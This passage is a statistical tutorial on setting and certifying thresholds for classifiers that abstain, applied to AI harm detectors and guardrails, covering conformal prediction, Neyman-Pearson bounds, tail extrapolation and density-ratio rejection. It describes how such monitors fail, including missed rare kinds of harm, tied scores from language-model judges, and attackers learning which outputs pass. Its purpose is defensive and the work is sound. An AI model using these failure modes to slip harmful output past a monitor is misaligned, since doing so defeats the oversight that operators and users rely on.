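Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, tested this method on four public datasets of chemical compounds. They trained a random forest (a vote among 500 decision trees) on half of each dataset, set the threshold on a quarter and tested on the rest. They used a label-coverage target of 90% and ten random splits. They then repeated the experiment with class-conditional conformal prediction, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, which sets a separate threshold for each class using only that class's calibration cases.

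| Rare class | Share of compounds | Label coverage of rare class, one threshold | Label coverage of rare class, separate thresholds | Lowest value a 90% average allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibits the enzyme BACE-1 | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 78% |
| Does not cross the blood–brain barrier | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 57% |
| Active in a cell-stress test | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 38% |
| Failed clinical trials for toxicity | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0% |

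The last column follows because overall label coverage is the average of the two classes' coverage, weighted by class size. A method can reach 90% by covering all of the common class and just enough of the rare class to make up the difference. In the cell-stress data, the common class makes up 83.8% of compounds, so the remaining 6.2 points require covering only 38% of the rare class, and the measured coverage was barely higher. If the rare class's share of the data is smaller than α, the method can reach the target without covering any of it. This is true of the toxicity data, where a classifier that always answered "not toxic" would have met the 90% target.

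Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov express the same arithmetic as an identity in which the rare class's shortfall equals the common class's surplus multiplied by the ratio of their sizes. The surplus has to be measured, so the identity cannot predict the failure from quantities known before training, as they say it does. Only the lowest possible value for the rare class is known in advance, and how near a classifier comes to it depends on how well it recognises that class. On the blood–brain barrier task, a pretrained chemical language model reached 72.4% with one threshold and a graph neural network reached 63.3%. Separate thresholds brought both to about 90%.

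The worst errors involved compounds with common structures. In one split, the random forest confidently misclassified 9 of the 13 rare-class compounds built on a plain benzene ring, but none of those with complex fused rings. Benzene rings are common in both classes, so these compounds were ambiguous rather than unusual.

### Where the extra abstentions fall

With one threshold, the classifier decided 95% of the blood–brain barrier compounds and was right on 89.7% of those. In the rare class, it decided 84% of the compounds and was right on only 58.4% of those, so it confidently misclassified about 35% of the whole class. With a separate threshold for each class, it decided 87% of the rare class and was right on 88.8% of those, which reduced the confident errors to about 10% of the class.

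With this improvement, more of the common class received both labels. The mean set size rose from 1.05 labels to 1.26, so at least 26% of all compounds received both. Only 13% of the rare class did, so at least 30% of the common class must have. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov write that overall acceptance barely changed, but the set sizes they report rule this out. On the cell-stress and toxicity data, at least 49% and 75% of compounds, respectively, received both labels.

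Their cost model counts only rare-class compounds, so it leaves out the extra errors and tests that separate thresholds cause among common-class compounds. It assigns 5 points to a wrong decision and half a point to a laboratory test, and on that basis separate thresholds save 1,557 points per 1,000 rare-class compounds. But among the roughly 3,260 common-class compounds that accompany them, separate thresholds add roughly 280 wrong decisions and at least 900 laboratory tests. These add about 1,850 points, which is more than the saving. Separate thresholds are therefore worthwhile only if missing a rare case is much worse than a false alarm. That is normally true of a harm detector, but the operator still has to pay for the reviews.

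*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) reports the same trade-off in a larger benchmark of 15 datasets on subjects such as card fraud, truck failures and oil spills. The rare class made up 0.17% to 30% of cases. Averaged over seven kinds of classifier, separate thresholds raised the rare class's label coverage from 30.5% to 92.2%, but also raised abstentions from 12.5% to 38.3% of cases. A single conformal threshold did worse than no conformal method. A plain cutoff that weighted a missed rare case ten times as heavily as a false alarm caught 80% of the rare class without abstaining.

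Singh and colleagues warn that class thresholds become unstable with fewer than 30 to 50 calibration cases from the rare class. Their oil-spill dataset has only about 50 spills to split among training, calibration and testing.

### Tuned thresholds on passport photographs

A developer could also give each class its own threshold without conformal theory, by choosing the two cutoffs that work best on the calibration data. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova, 2026) compared the two approaches on synthetic passport photographs. For each of 14 requirements, such as open eyes or no sunglasses, a classifier judged the photograph compliant or in violation, or asked for a retake.

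The single conformal threshold failed here too. On the requirement that a photograph not be posterised (reduced to a few flat colours), its sets included the true label for only 37% of violations. With separate thresholds, the average over ten splits was between 89% and 92% on every requirement. The tuned rules nevertheless made about as few errors:

| Rule | Violations passed as compliant | False alarms | Retakes |
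|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 6.3% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Chow's rule, tuned | 3.9% | 2.7% | 9.6% |
| Two thresholds, tuned | 4.8% | 1.5% | 7.3% |
| Conformal, one threshold | 4.9% | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| Conformal, one threshold per class | 3.9% | 3.9% | 10.4% |

With two classes, all four abstaining rules are cutoffs on the same score. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova show that the single conformal threshold is Chow's rule with a particular confidence level, and that separate conformal thresholds are a two-threshold rule. The rules differ only in how they set the cutoffs. Tuning picks the cutoffs that did best on past data, which gives no guarantee about violations in new data. The class-conditional method sets them by a formula that limits the share of violations passed to 10%. A developer who prefers the tuned rule can certify it afterwards by testing it on fresh violations and applying the exact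 binomial bound.

The conformal guarantee is also weaker than a certificate, because it holds only on average over possible calibration sets. On posterised photographs, the class-conditional method's label coverage ranged from 77% to 98% across the ten splits. Some of that spread comes from small test sets, but a developer with an unlucky calibration set has no assurance that the miss rate is below 10%.

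### The Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give a way to choose a threshold that does come with a certificate. The name refers to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, whose hypothesis tests put a ceiling on one kind of error and then make the other as rare as possible. The algorithm is an "umbrella" because it works with any classifier that produces a score. For a harm detector, where a higher score means more likely harmful, it has four steps:

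1. Keep n harmful examples out of training.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank j, calculate the probability v(j) that the true miss rate would exceed α if the j-th lowest score became the threshold.
4. Choose the highest rank for which v(j) is at most δ, and pass only outputs that score below the threshold.

To find v(j), let q be the score below which exactly a share α of all harmful outputs fall. A threshold above q misses more than α. The j-th lowest held-out score lies above q only if fewer than j of the n held-out scores fall below q. Each falls below q with probability α, independently of the others, so the number that do is binomial:

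v(j) = Σ C(n, i) α^i (1 − α)^(n − i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, j − 1

Take 100 held-out harmful examples and a limit of 10%. The table shows where different methods would put the threshold.

| Threshold | Held-out examples missed | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0 | 0.003% |
| 5th lowest (umbrella algorithm, δ = 0.05) | 4 | 2.4% |
| 6th lowest | 5 | 5.8% |
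| 10th lowest (class-conditional conformal) | 9 | 45% |
| 11th lowest (observed miss rate of 10%) | 10 | 58% |

Tong and colleagues confirmed the problem with the last row by simulating 1,000 datasets with a 5% error limit. When they chose the threshold by the observed error rate, only about half of the classifiers stayed within the limit, and cross-validation did no better. With the umbrella algorithm, at least 95% did.

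The strictest available threshold is the lowest held-out score, for which v(1) = (1 − α)^n. If v(1) exceeds δ, no rank meets the condition, so n must be at least ln δ / ln(1 − α). This is the zero-error sample size, because a threshold at the lowest held-out score misses none of the held-out examples. In general, v(j) ≤ δ is the exact binomial condition for j − 1 misses, so a larger sample allows a threshold at a higher rank. The developer does not have to divide δ among the ranks, because the chosen rank depends only on n, α and δ, not on the scores.

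The conformal threshold needs fewer examples because its guarantee is weaker. For a 10% limit on the miss rate, it needs 9 examples from the class, while a certificate at 95% confidence needs 29. With only 9 examples, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10% is 0.9^9, or about 39%.

Rare classes often don't have even this many examples. Tong and colleagues applied their algorithm to forecasts of state-led mass killings, using 6,365 observations, of which only 60 preceded the start of a mass killing. Holding out half of those 60 leaves 30 examples. At 90% confidence, that is enough for a 10% limit, which needs 22, but not for a 5% limit, which needs 45. Tong and colleagues suggested a 20% limit on missed killings for users willing to accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases.

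*Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2018) describes 181 lung-cancer patients, 31 of whom had the rarer type, mesothelioma. Without assumptions about the distribution, a 5% error limit at 95% confidence needs 59 held-out mesothelioma cases, nearly twice as many as exist. The paper's alternative has no minimum sample size, but it assumes that the measurements in each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with the same spread and correlations in both classes. It calculates the threshold from the estimated curve. The assumption replaces the missing data, and it matters most in the far tail, where there are no examples to check it against. The same assumption would be hard to defend for harmful text, which is a mixture of different kinds.

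### Two thresholds with abstention between them

Running the umbrella algorithm once on each class sets both thresholds of a detector that can abstain. The harmful examples set the lower threshold L, and the harmless examples set the upper threshold U in the same way, counting down from the highest score. Using δ/2 for each threshold makes both error limits hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Harmless examples are plentiful, so the number of harmful examples almost always determines how low the limits can go.

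If L is above U, the detector doesn't need to abstain, because any single threshold between the two keeps both error rates within their limits. Conformal prediction produces empty sets in this region because both labels fail their tests. Among the passport decisions, 6% had empty sets and 4% had both labels, so more than half of the retakes weren't needed to meet the 10% limits. But deciding those cases would have used up the margin below those limits and passed more violations than the 3.9% in the table.

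The two limits fix the error rates, and outputs that can't be classified within those limits go to review. Suppose that harmless scores follow a bell curve and harmful scores follow the same curve shifted upward by two standard deviations. Limiting both error rates to 1% then sends 62% of harmless outputs to review. A shift of four standard deviations reduces this to 3.7%, but it rises to 17% if the miss rate is limited to 0.1%.

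### One-sided prediction

A developer can build abstention into a classifier's training instead of setting thresholds on an existing score. In *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction*, Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama (2020) learn a separate region for each class, as large as possible while containing few cases from other classes. The classifier abstains on everything outside the regions. The regions can overlap, but at a target error rate ε the overlap holds at most 2ε of all cases, so assigning those cases arbitrarily does little harm. On CIFAR-10, at a target error rate of 0.5%, this classifier decided 64.1% of images, compared with 59.3% for a threshold on an ordinary network's confidence. At 1%, the figures were 74.0% and 67.2%.

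These targets limit the total error. For the "safe" region, this is the share of all outputs that are harmful and fall inside it, or the undetected harm rate. If 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, a "safe" region containing every output would meet a target of 0.5%. Gangrade and colleagues note that their approach extends to a separate limit for each class, and a harm detector would need that version. Their theory guarantees the target only up to a margin that shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and some of their classifiers slightly exceeded the target on test images. It is therefore best to use one-sided prediction for training and then set the thresholds on held-out examples with the umbrella algorithm.

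### Rare kinds of harm within the harmful class

Even with separate limits for "harmful" and "harmless", each error rate is still an average over everything in its class. In 2021, researchers at the Stanford AI Lab measured how abstention affects subgroups in five datasets. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Most patients with this condition already had a chest drain, and a classifier can learn to look for the drain instead of the fluid. Abstaining on low-confidence cases raised average accuracy but barely helped patients who had fluid and no drain, who were untreated and would benefit most from a diagnosis. On a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst-served group fell as the classifier abstained more. On a dataset of toxic online comments, accuracy on the worst-served group sometimes fell, and it never rose by more than 10 points until the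 classifier was deciding very few cases.

The Stanford AI Lab researchers trace this to each group's accuracy before any abstention. For many common distributions of confidence, abstaining raises a group's accuracy on decided cases if that accuracy started above 50%, and lowers it if it started below. In a worked example, each harmful output has a margin that is positive if the detector is right and negative if it is wrong, and is farther from zero when the detector is more confident. The margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for a familiar kind of harm and on −0.5 for an unfamiliar kind. The detector abstains when the margin is between −1 and 1.

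| Kind of harm | Missed without abstention | Missed with abstention | Error rate on decided cases, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 16% | 2.3% | 16% → 4.4% |
| Unfamiliar | 69% | 31% | 69% → 82% |

Abstention reduces misses by a factor of seven for the familiar kind of output, but by only a little more than half for the unfamiliar kind. The detector is confident but wrong on most of the unfamiliar outputs it still classifies.

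A certificate for the whole harmful class can allow a high miss rate for one kind of harm. If that kind makes up a share w of harmful outputs, a miss rate of at most α for the class allows a miss rate of up to α/w for that kind. With a 1% limit, a detector could miss every output of a kind that makes up 1% of the class.

The remedies require someone to name the kinds of harm in advance. In the Stanford experiments, Group DRO, a training method that minimises the highest loss of any group, made accuracy more equal across subgroups, and subgroups with equal accuracy before abstention then gained from it at about the same rate. The method needs a group label on every training example. Tong and colleagues sketch an extension of the umbrella algorithm that sets a threshold for each of several protected classes, such as a more dangerous cancer and a less dangerous one. Applied to ten kinds of harm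 with a 1% limit on each, the extension would need at least 299 held-out examples of every kind, or 528 if all ten limits have to hold together at 95% confidence.

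## A worked harm detector with 200 known harmful outputs

Separate limits for each kind of harm need more harmful examples than many developers have. The following example uses invented counts to show how much a developer can establish with 200.

Before looking at any results, a developer divides a detector's scores into four bands. The calibration set contains 200 outputs known to be harmful and 20,000 harmless ones, which fall into the bands as follows:

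| Band | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A (lowest scores) | 0 | 19,000 |
| B | 3 | 900 |
| C | 12 | 80 |
| D (highest scores) | 185 | 20 |

The detector flags everything in band D, which blocks 0.1% of harmless outputs. The developer then decides which of the other bands to pass and which to send to reviewers:

| Bands passed | Bands referred | Harmful outputs missed | Upper 95% limit on the miss rate | Harmless outputs referred |
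|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | 0 of 200 | 1.5% | 980 (4.9%) |
| A and B | C | 3 of 200 (1.5%) | 3.8% | 80 (0.4%) |
| A, B and C | None | 15 of 200 (7.5%) | 11.3% | 0 |

The limits come from the exact binomial bound. If the detector misses none of the 200 harmful outputs, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.5%. Referring more outputs cannot lower this limit, because it depends only on the number of harmful examples and the number of misses.

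Each limit holds only if the developer chose that row before seeing the counts. A developer who sees the counts and then chooses between passing band A alone and passing bands A and B must use δ = 0.025 for each option, which raises the limits to 1.8% and 4.3%. The developer can avoid this correction by setting a limit in advance, such as 4%, and testing the rows in order from the strictest, as in fixed-sequence testing. Band A alone and bands A and B together meet the 4% limit, but adding band C exceeds it.

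### Why the middle bands go to review

Most harmful outputs score high and most harmless ones score low, so the bands in between, B and C, hold only 995 of the 20,200 cases, or 4.9%. The developer cannot estimate the error rate in these bands precisely from so few cases, but sending them all to reviewers takes little work.

Suppose the miss rate has to stay below 2%. Passing band B would miss 3 of the 200 harmful examples, or 1.5%, but 200 examples are too few to show that the true rate is below 2%. A detector with a true miss rate of 3.8% would miss three or fewer of the 200 examples 5% of the time, so a rate almost twice the limit can't be ruled out. Certifying 2% at the same observed rate would take roughly 2,200 harmful examples, so a developer with only 200 should refer band B. Flagging bands B and C would protect against misses equally well, but it would block 5% of harmless outputs.

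Review is much more efficient in band C than in band B. Referring the 80 harmless outputs in band C lowers the limit by 7.5 percentage points, while referring the 900 in band B lowers it by only 2.3. If the system produces a million outputs a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers of band C would read about 4,000 outputs a day to find about 6 harmful ones. Reviewers of band B would read about 45,000 to find one or two, or just under four if the upper limit is the true rate. Even at that rate, reviewing band B is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 12,000 times as bad as a review. An operator who has to certify a limit of 2% must review band B anyway, but one who can choose the limit might review only band C.

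### Coarse scores leave few thresholds

A threshold inside band B is a compromise. If the developer sets it by rank, as the umbrella algorithm does, the limit is 2.35% with one harmful example below the threshold and 3.1% with two. These thresholds exist only if the detector gives different scores to the outputs in band B. If they all have the same score, a developer who needs a 2.5% limit has to refer all 900 harmless outputs.

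Language models that report a probability in words or digits often produce such ties. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) compared three classifiers that scored emails for phishing and spam. BERT, a small language model they trained for the task, produced 1,176 distinct scores. Two larger but now outdated general models were asked for a probability without task training. Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 11 distinct scores, and GPT-4o produced 10.

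ConformalGuard limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about misses. It compares each email with 2,000 legitimate ones and calculates p = (1 + c)/2,001, where c is the number of legitimate emails that score at least as high. Flagging emails with p at or below 1% limits the average false alarm rate to 1%, if future legitimate emails resemble the 2,000. This allows at most 19 of the 2,000 to score at or above the flagging threshold. When many emails share a score, lowering the threshold to that score can add dozens at once, so the threshold may have to stay much higher than it would without ties.

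The table gives the miss rate on 4,080 unwanted emails, followed by the false alarm rate on 3,911 legitimate ones.

| False alarm limit | BERT | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.2% / 0.1% | 96.0% / 0.0% | 43.6% / 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 0.8% / 0.3% | 27.1% / 0.2% | 43.6% / 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.5% / 0.6% | 12.5% / 0.8% | 43.6% / 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.1% / 5.2% | 12.5% / 0.8% | 11.3% / 1.5% |
| 10% | 0.0% / 9.7% | 3.0% / 6.0% | 4.7% / 6.7% |

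BERT's miss rate falls steadily as the limit loosens, while the other two change in jumps. GPT-4o has the same threshold at limits of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, and its next threshold has a false alarm rate of 1.5%. Because of this gap, no test email reached the specialist with GPT-4o's scores, although the system is designed to send emails with p between 0.5% and 1% to a specialist and block those with lower values.

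Recalibrating the scores did not help. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the scores, cannot separate emails with the same score. For Claude Sonnet 4, a threshold tuned on separate validation data to meet a 1% target gave a false alarm rate of 4.0%, and neither method changed that rate.

Two other methods separated some ties. Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with random variation in its answers and averaged three scores per email, which produced 105 distinct values, up from 33 with a single run. At the 1% limit, averaging lowered the miss rate from 71.5% to 26.8%, and the false alarm rate stayed near 0.5%. Breaking ties at random lowered GPT-4o's miss rate to 20.0%, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on the random number, so the same email could pass one day and not the next, which an operator would find hard to explain.

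A harm detector has the same problem at the other end of the scale, where harmful examples with tied scores limit where the threshold for passing outputs can be set. Its developer should count the distinct scores near that threshold before collecting more examples, because extra examples cannot add thresholds between the scores the detector can produce.

### Fitting a curve to the low tail

A developer who needs a limit below 1.5% might fit a smooth curve to the 200 harmful scores and calculate how much of it lies below the pass threshold. The result depends heavily on which curve the developer picks.

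If the threshold is four scale units below the centre of the harmful scores, a normal curve puts 0.003% of them below it. A Student-t curve with 4 degrees of freedom, which has a similar shape near the centre but heavier tails, puts 0.8% there, about 250 times as much. If the Student-t curve is right, the chance that none of the 200 examples falls below the threshold is (1 − 0.008)^200, or about 20%. A developer who drew such a sample and fitted the normal curve could report a miss rate of 0.003% when the true rate is 0.8%. The exact bound of 1.5% would still be correct.

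Part of this difference is because the Student-t curve is wider overall. If both curves have the same standard deviation, the Student-t curve's share below the threshold falls to 0.0024, which is still 76 times the normal curve's. But the sample is then even less informative, because it has a 62% chance of containing no example below the threshold.

The scores of harmful outputs may not follow any single smooth curve. Suppose that 1% of harmful outputs are in a language the detector cannot process, and that all of them score as low as ordinary harmless text. The chance that a random sample of 200 harmful outputs includes none of these is 0.99^200, or 13%. A curve fitted to such a sample could match it perfectly and still miss the whole group.

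### What extreme value theory adds and assumes

Extreme value theory gives a reason to prefer the generalized Pareto family of curves for the tail. Its main result is that the values beyond a high threshold tend towards a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) compares this result to the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent measurements tend towards a normal curve whatever the original distribution. Both results hold under mild conditions.

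For a harm detector, the relevant extremes are harmful outputs with unusually low scores, so the developer reverses the scale. Let X be larger when the score is lower, and let u be a high value of X. The chance that a value already above u exceeds it by more than y is approximately

P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ)

σ sets the scale and γ sets the shape. If γ is positive, the tail is heavy and shrinks slowly. If γ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), which shrinks exponentially. If γ is negative, the tail ends at a finite point. A normal distribution has γ = 0, and a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom has γ = 0.25. The developer can therefore estimate how heavy the tail is from the data, instead of assuming it by choosing a particular curve.

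To estimate the miss rate at a very low score, the developer multiplies this chance by the share of examples beyond u. In the constructed example, 15 of the 200 harmful outputs score below band D. If u is the edge of that band, the share beyond it is 7.5%. Three possible shapes give these estimates for a pass threshold 5σ beyond u:

| Shape γ | Chance of going 5σ beyond u | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|
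| −0.2 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 0.0067 | 0.05% |
| 0.25 | 0.039 | 0.29% |

Fifteen examples are too few to distinguish these shapes. The usual large-sample formula for the standard error of γ is (1 + γ)/√k, where k is the number of examples beyond u. With k = 15 and γ = 0, the standard error is 0.26, so all three shapes have a γ within one standard error of zero.

Moving u closer to the centre brings in more examples, but the Pareto formula may not fit there. Engelke and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. They also point out that data alone carry no information about regions without observations, so any guarantee there needs further assumptions. Extreme value theory assumes that the tail settles into the Pareto form and is already close to it at u. The first assumption holds for most textbook distributions, but a small, separate group of low-scoring harmful outputs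 could break the second.

Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, tested how well such extrapolation works. With n calibration examples, ordinary conformal prediction returns an infinite range for any error rate below 1/(n + 1), which is about 0.5% with 200 examples. Pasche and colleagues fitted a Pareto tail to the most extreme 5% of calibration scores to set limits for error rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. They repeated the simulation 100 times with each of three sample sizes, from 1,000 to 10,000.

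With Student-t noise and small samples, limits taken directly from the fitted tail failed more often than allowed, especially at the lowest error rates. Pasche and colleagues therefore used the upper end of a confidence interval around the estimate. The most cautious kind of interval met the target in every simulation that used ideal predictions. With predictions from a neural network, it fell slightly short in one case, at 1 in 100,000 with the largest sample. At that error rate and with 1,000 calibration scores, 50 of them in the fitted tail, the calculation failed numerically in up to 85% of repetitions. Moving the threshold slightly often fixed this. In the constructed example, the same 5% rule would put 10 of the 200 harmful outputs in the fitted tail.

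They also forecast the flow of the river Aare in Bern, using 10 years of data for calibration and 38 for testing. Their limits met the target with every prediction model, even for the limit that the river should exceed on only 1 day in 10,000. That check is weak because the river would exceed a correct limit only about 1.4 times in 38 years. If days were independent, a limit with twice the permitted failure rate would have nearly a one-in-four chance of being exceeded at most once in that period. Pasche and colleagues left out the data after 1999 because of a major shift in the distribution.

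This kind of extrapolation is useful for estimating rare failures, and researchers also use it to forecast rare behaviour of language models. But with 200 examples it cannot replace the exact bound in a certificate, because the result depends on the shape of the tail where there are no data.

### Bounding prevalence and the miss rate separately

A developer can certify a much lower undetected harm rate without extrapolating. That rate is the prevalence times the miss rate, and separate samples can bound the two factors. With δ = 0.025 for each, the calculation has three steps:

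1. Label 37,000 random outputs from actual use. If none is harmful, the prevalence is at most −ln(0.025)/37,000, or about 0.0001.
2. Run the detector on the 200 known harmful outputs. If it misses none, the miss rate is at most 1 − 0.025^(1/200), or about 1.8%.
3. Multiply the two limits, which gives about 0.0000018.

Splitting δ this way, known as a Bonferroni correction, makes the product a valid 95% limit. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version for M kinds of event recorded in the same n trials. With 95% confidence, every kind that never occurred has a probability of at most ln(M/0.05)/n. For ten kinds of harm and 37,000 outputs, this limit is about 0.00014 for each kind. The developer has to count all ten kinds, because the 95% guarantee would not hold if the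 correction covered only the kinds that did not appear.

Certifying a rate of 0.0000018 directly would take about 1.6 million random outputs with no undetected harm among them. That is 44 times as many as the two-part method needs, because the two-part method also uses the known harmful examples.

The random sample will probably contain no harmful outputs only if harm is rarer than 1 in 10,000. At that prevalence, 37,000 outputs would contain 3.7 harmful ones on average, and the chance of finding none is only 2.5%. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 69%. The method still works if the sample contains some harmful outputs. With three, and no misses among the 200 known harmful outputs, the limit is about 0.0000043.

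Multiplying two separate limits is valid but more conservative than necessary, because it allows for both rates being near their worst values at once. Engineers have the same problem when they test the parts of a machine separately. Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, gives an example with two components that must both work, one of which passed all 6 of its tests and the other all 8. At 90% confidence, multiplying separate limits certifies a system reliability of at least 42%, while Buehler's method, which analyzes the two sets of results together, certifies at least 68%.

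In the constructed example, Buehler's method can lower the limit on the prevalence times the miss rate to about 0.0000003, a sixth of the simple product. If the true value were any higher, the chance of finding no harm in 37,000 outputs and no misses among the 200 known harmful outputs would be under 5%.

The developer has to rank the possible results before the test, and the improvement depends on that ranking. The result with no harm and no misses must rank above every other. Ranking by the estimated undetected harm rate would tie it with a sample full of harmful outputs with no misses, since both estimates are zero. The limit would then have to cover both cases and would rise to about 1.5%.

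### Whether the known harmful outputs resemble those in use

The prevalence limit covers any kind of harm that the labellers can recognise, because it comes from a random sample of outputs in actual use. The miss-rate limit holds only if the 200 known examples are like random draws from the harmful outputs in use. Developers often collect such examples from published test sets, staff who write attacks, and past incidents that somebody noticed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) shows that results on familiar examples can be misleading. The guardrail model that did best on public test prompts had 91.0% accuracy on those prompts but only 33.8% on newly written ones.

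Suppose that 10% of harmful outputs in use are of a kind missing from the 200 examples, and that the detector misses all of them. The miss rate could then reach 90% × 1.8% + 10% = 11.6%, and the undetected harm rate could reach 0.000012, more than six times the certified limit. If none of the harmful outputs in use resemble the examples, only the prevalence limit of 0.0001 still holds. The certified limit is 55 times lower than this, and that reduction depends entirely on the 200 examples being representative.

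The random sample contained no harmful outputs, so the developer cannot use it to check directly whether the 200 examples are typical of harmful outputs found in use. The developer can test this only indirectly, by setting the threshold without the harmful examples from one source, such as user reports, and then running the detector on them. If the detector misses many of them, it will probably also miss kinds of harm that nobody has collected.

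Bista and colleagues ran this kind of test on legitimate emails. They calibrated a threshold for BERT on one collection, with a 1% limit on false alarms, and it produced 2.1% false alarms on another. A threshold for GPT-4o, calibrated on the second collection and tested on the first, produced 1.7%. For harmful outputs, good results from such a test would be encouraging but not conclusive, since some kind of harm may be missing from all the known sources.

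### Abstaining on unfamiliar outputs

The developer could also refer outputs that are unlike the calibration data, since the score bands cannot identify them. A conservative classifier is a rule that abstains on cases that are much more common in use than in training.

Let p(x) be the probability of output x in the training distribution, and q(x) its predicted probability in use. The rule trusts the classifier's decision on x with probability

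min(1, d × p(x)/q(x))

and abstains otherwise. The number d sets how much more common an output may become before the rule starts to abstain. With d = 2, outputs on a topic that grew from 1% of training data to 4% of use would get an automatic decision half the time. For a topic that grew from 0.01% to 1%, the figure would be 2%.

The formula follows from a worst-case argument. Suppose we know that a classifier's average loss on the training distribution is small, but not where its errors occur. In the worst case, they all fall on the outputs whose share grew most between training and use. Under the rule, outputs like x that get an automatic decision make up at most d × p(x) of all outputs in use. The average loss from automatic errors in use is therefore at most d times the average loss in training, wherever the errors fall. If the undetected harm rate was at most 0.0000018 on the original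 traffic, a rule with d = 2 keeps it at or below 0.0000036 on new traffic. This assumes that the rule applies to every output the detector would pass, that p and q are correct, and that the same output is as likely to be harmful as before.

The rule still accepts the classifier's decision on a few very unfamiliar outputs, chosen at random. An operator who objects can refer every output for which q(x)/p(x) exceeds d, which keeps the same limit but increases referrals. A harder problem is that the basic analysis assumes the rule's decisions do not change later inputs, whereas attackers who learn which outputs pass will produce more of them.

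*Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (Soen, Husain and colleagues, 2024) also uses a ratio of two distributions, but to find cases with high expected loss rather than unfamiliar cases. It compares the real data distribution with an idealised one on which the classifier would perform better, and a penalty keeps the two close. The classifier abstains where the idealised distribution puts much less weight than the real one. In the simplest version, the ratio of idealised to real weight is proportional to e^(−L(x)/λ), where L(x) is the expected loss on case x and λ controls how closely the two distributions must match.

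This formula does not include how common x is. The expected loss comes from the classifier's own probabilities, so the method abstains only when the classifier is unsure. A harmful output in an unfamiliar language would therefore pass if the detector gave it a confident low score. Soen and colleagues show that the method reduces to Chow's rule when the classifier's probabilities are exact.

The method works well for ordinary uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 90.2% to 97.2% while deciding 80% of the images, compared with 95.5% for the best of the four other methods Soen and colleagues tested. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, some of the others did just as well. Soen and colleagues also trained classifiers with a quarter of the labels changed at random, but their test images always came from the same source as the training images, so the results give no evidence about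 unfamiliar cases.

A true density rule is hard to apply to text because it requires accurate values of p(x) and q(x), and text varies in too many ways. Suppose a developer describes each output by ten features and divides each feature into four ranges, which gives 4^10 combinations, or just over a million. The 200 harmful examples can fill at most 200 of them, and the 37,000 random outputs can fill at most 3.5%. Most combinations will have no data, so the developer has to estimate p and q from a model of the text.

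Small errors in such a model compound quickly. If it overstates q(x)/p(x) by 5% on each of 100 independent features, the overall ratio is about 130 times too high, and the rule refers ordinary outputs. A feature that always changes, such as the date, can make every new output look unfamiliar. Engelke and colleagues note that extreme value methods have even less data to work with in many dimensions, because they use only the most extreme part of the sample.

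Using fewer features makes the densities easier to estimate, but the rule cannot detect outputs that are unusual only in the omitted features. If the developer omits language, for example, a harmful reply in a language absent from training may look the same as a familiar harmless one.

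## Guardrails for moderation, tool calls and attacks: when a certificate can be issued

When a developer tests a detector on 200 harmful examples, the chance that the result will support a certificate can be low even if the detector is good. This chance is easy to calculate before the test. It matters most for guardrails, the filters that allow or block an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions, because operators often want a separate guarantee for each tool or each type of banned content.

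*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the validity of a certification procedure from its availability. A procedure is valid if it issues a false certificate with probability at most δ. A procedure that never issues a certificate meets this definition but is useless. Availability is the probability that the procedure issues a certificate.

### Calculating availability

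Suppose that a developer tests a fixed threshold on n decided cases, with an error limit α and an allowed failure probability γ. The exact binomial bound is at or below α exactly when the observed number of errors, or fewer, would have a probability of at most γ at a true error rate of α. This gives the largest number of errors, e*, that still earns a certificate:

e* = the largest e for which Σ C(n, i) α^i (1 − α)^(n − i) ≤ γ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, e

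If the true error rate is r, availability is the probability of making e* errors or fewer at that rate:

availability = Σ C(n, i) r^i (1 − r)^(n − i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, e*

With 179 decided cases, a limit of 10% and γ = 0.05, e* is 11, because at a true error rate of 10% the chance of 11 or fewer errors is 4.9% and the chance of 12 or fewer is 8.4%. A classifier with a true error rate of 5% makes 11 or fewer errors 81% of the time.

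With J groups, each with its own certificate, dividing δ equally gives γ = δ/J. Priye and colleagues calculated how many decided cases each group needs for 80% availability, again with a 10% limit, a 5% true error rate and δ = 0.05:

| Groups | Decided cases per group | Total |
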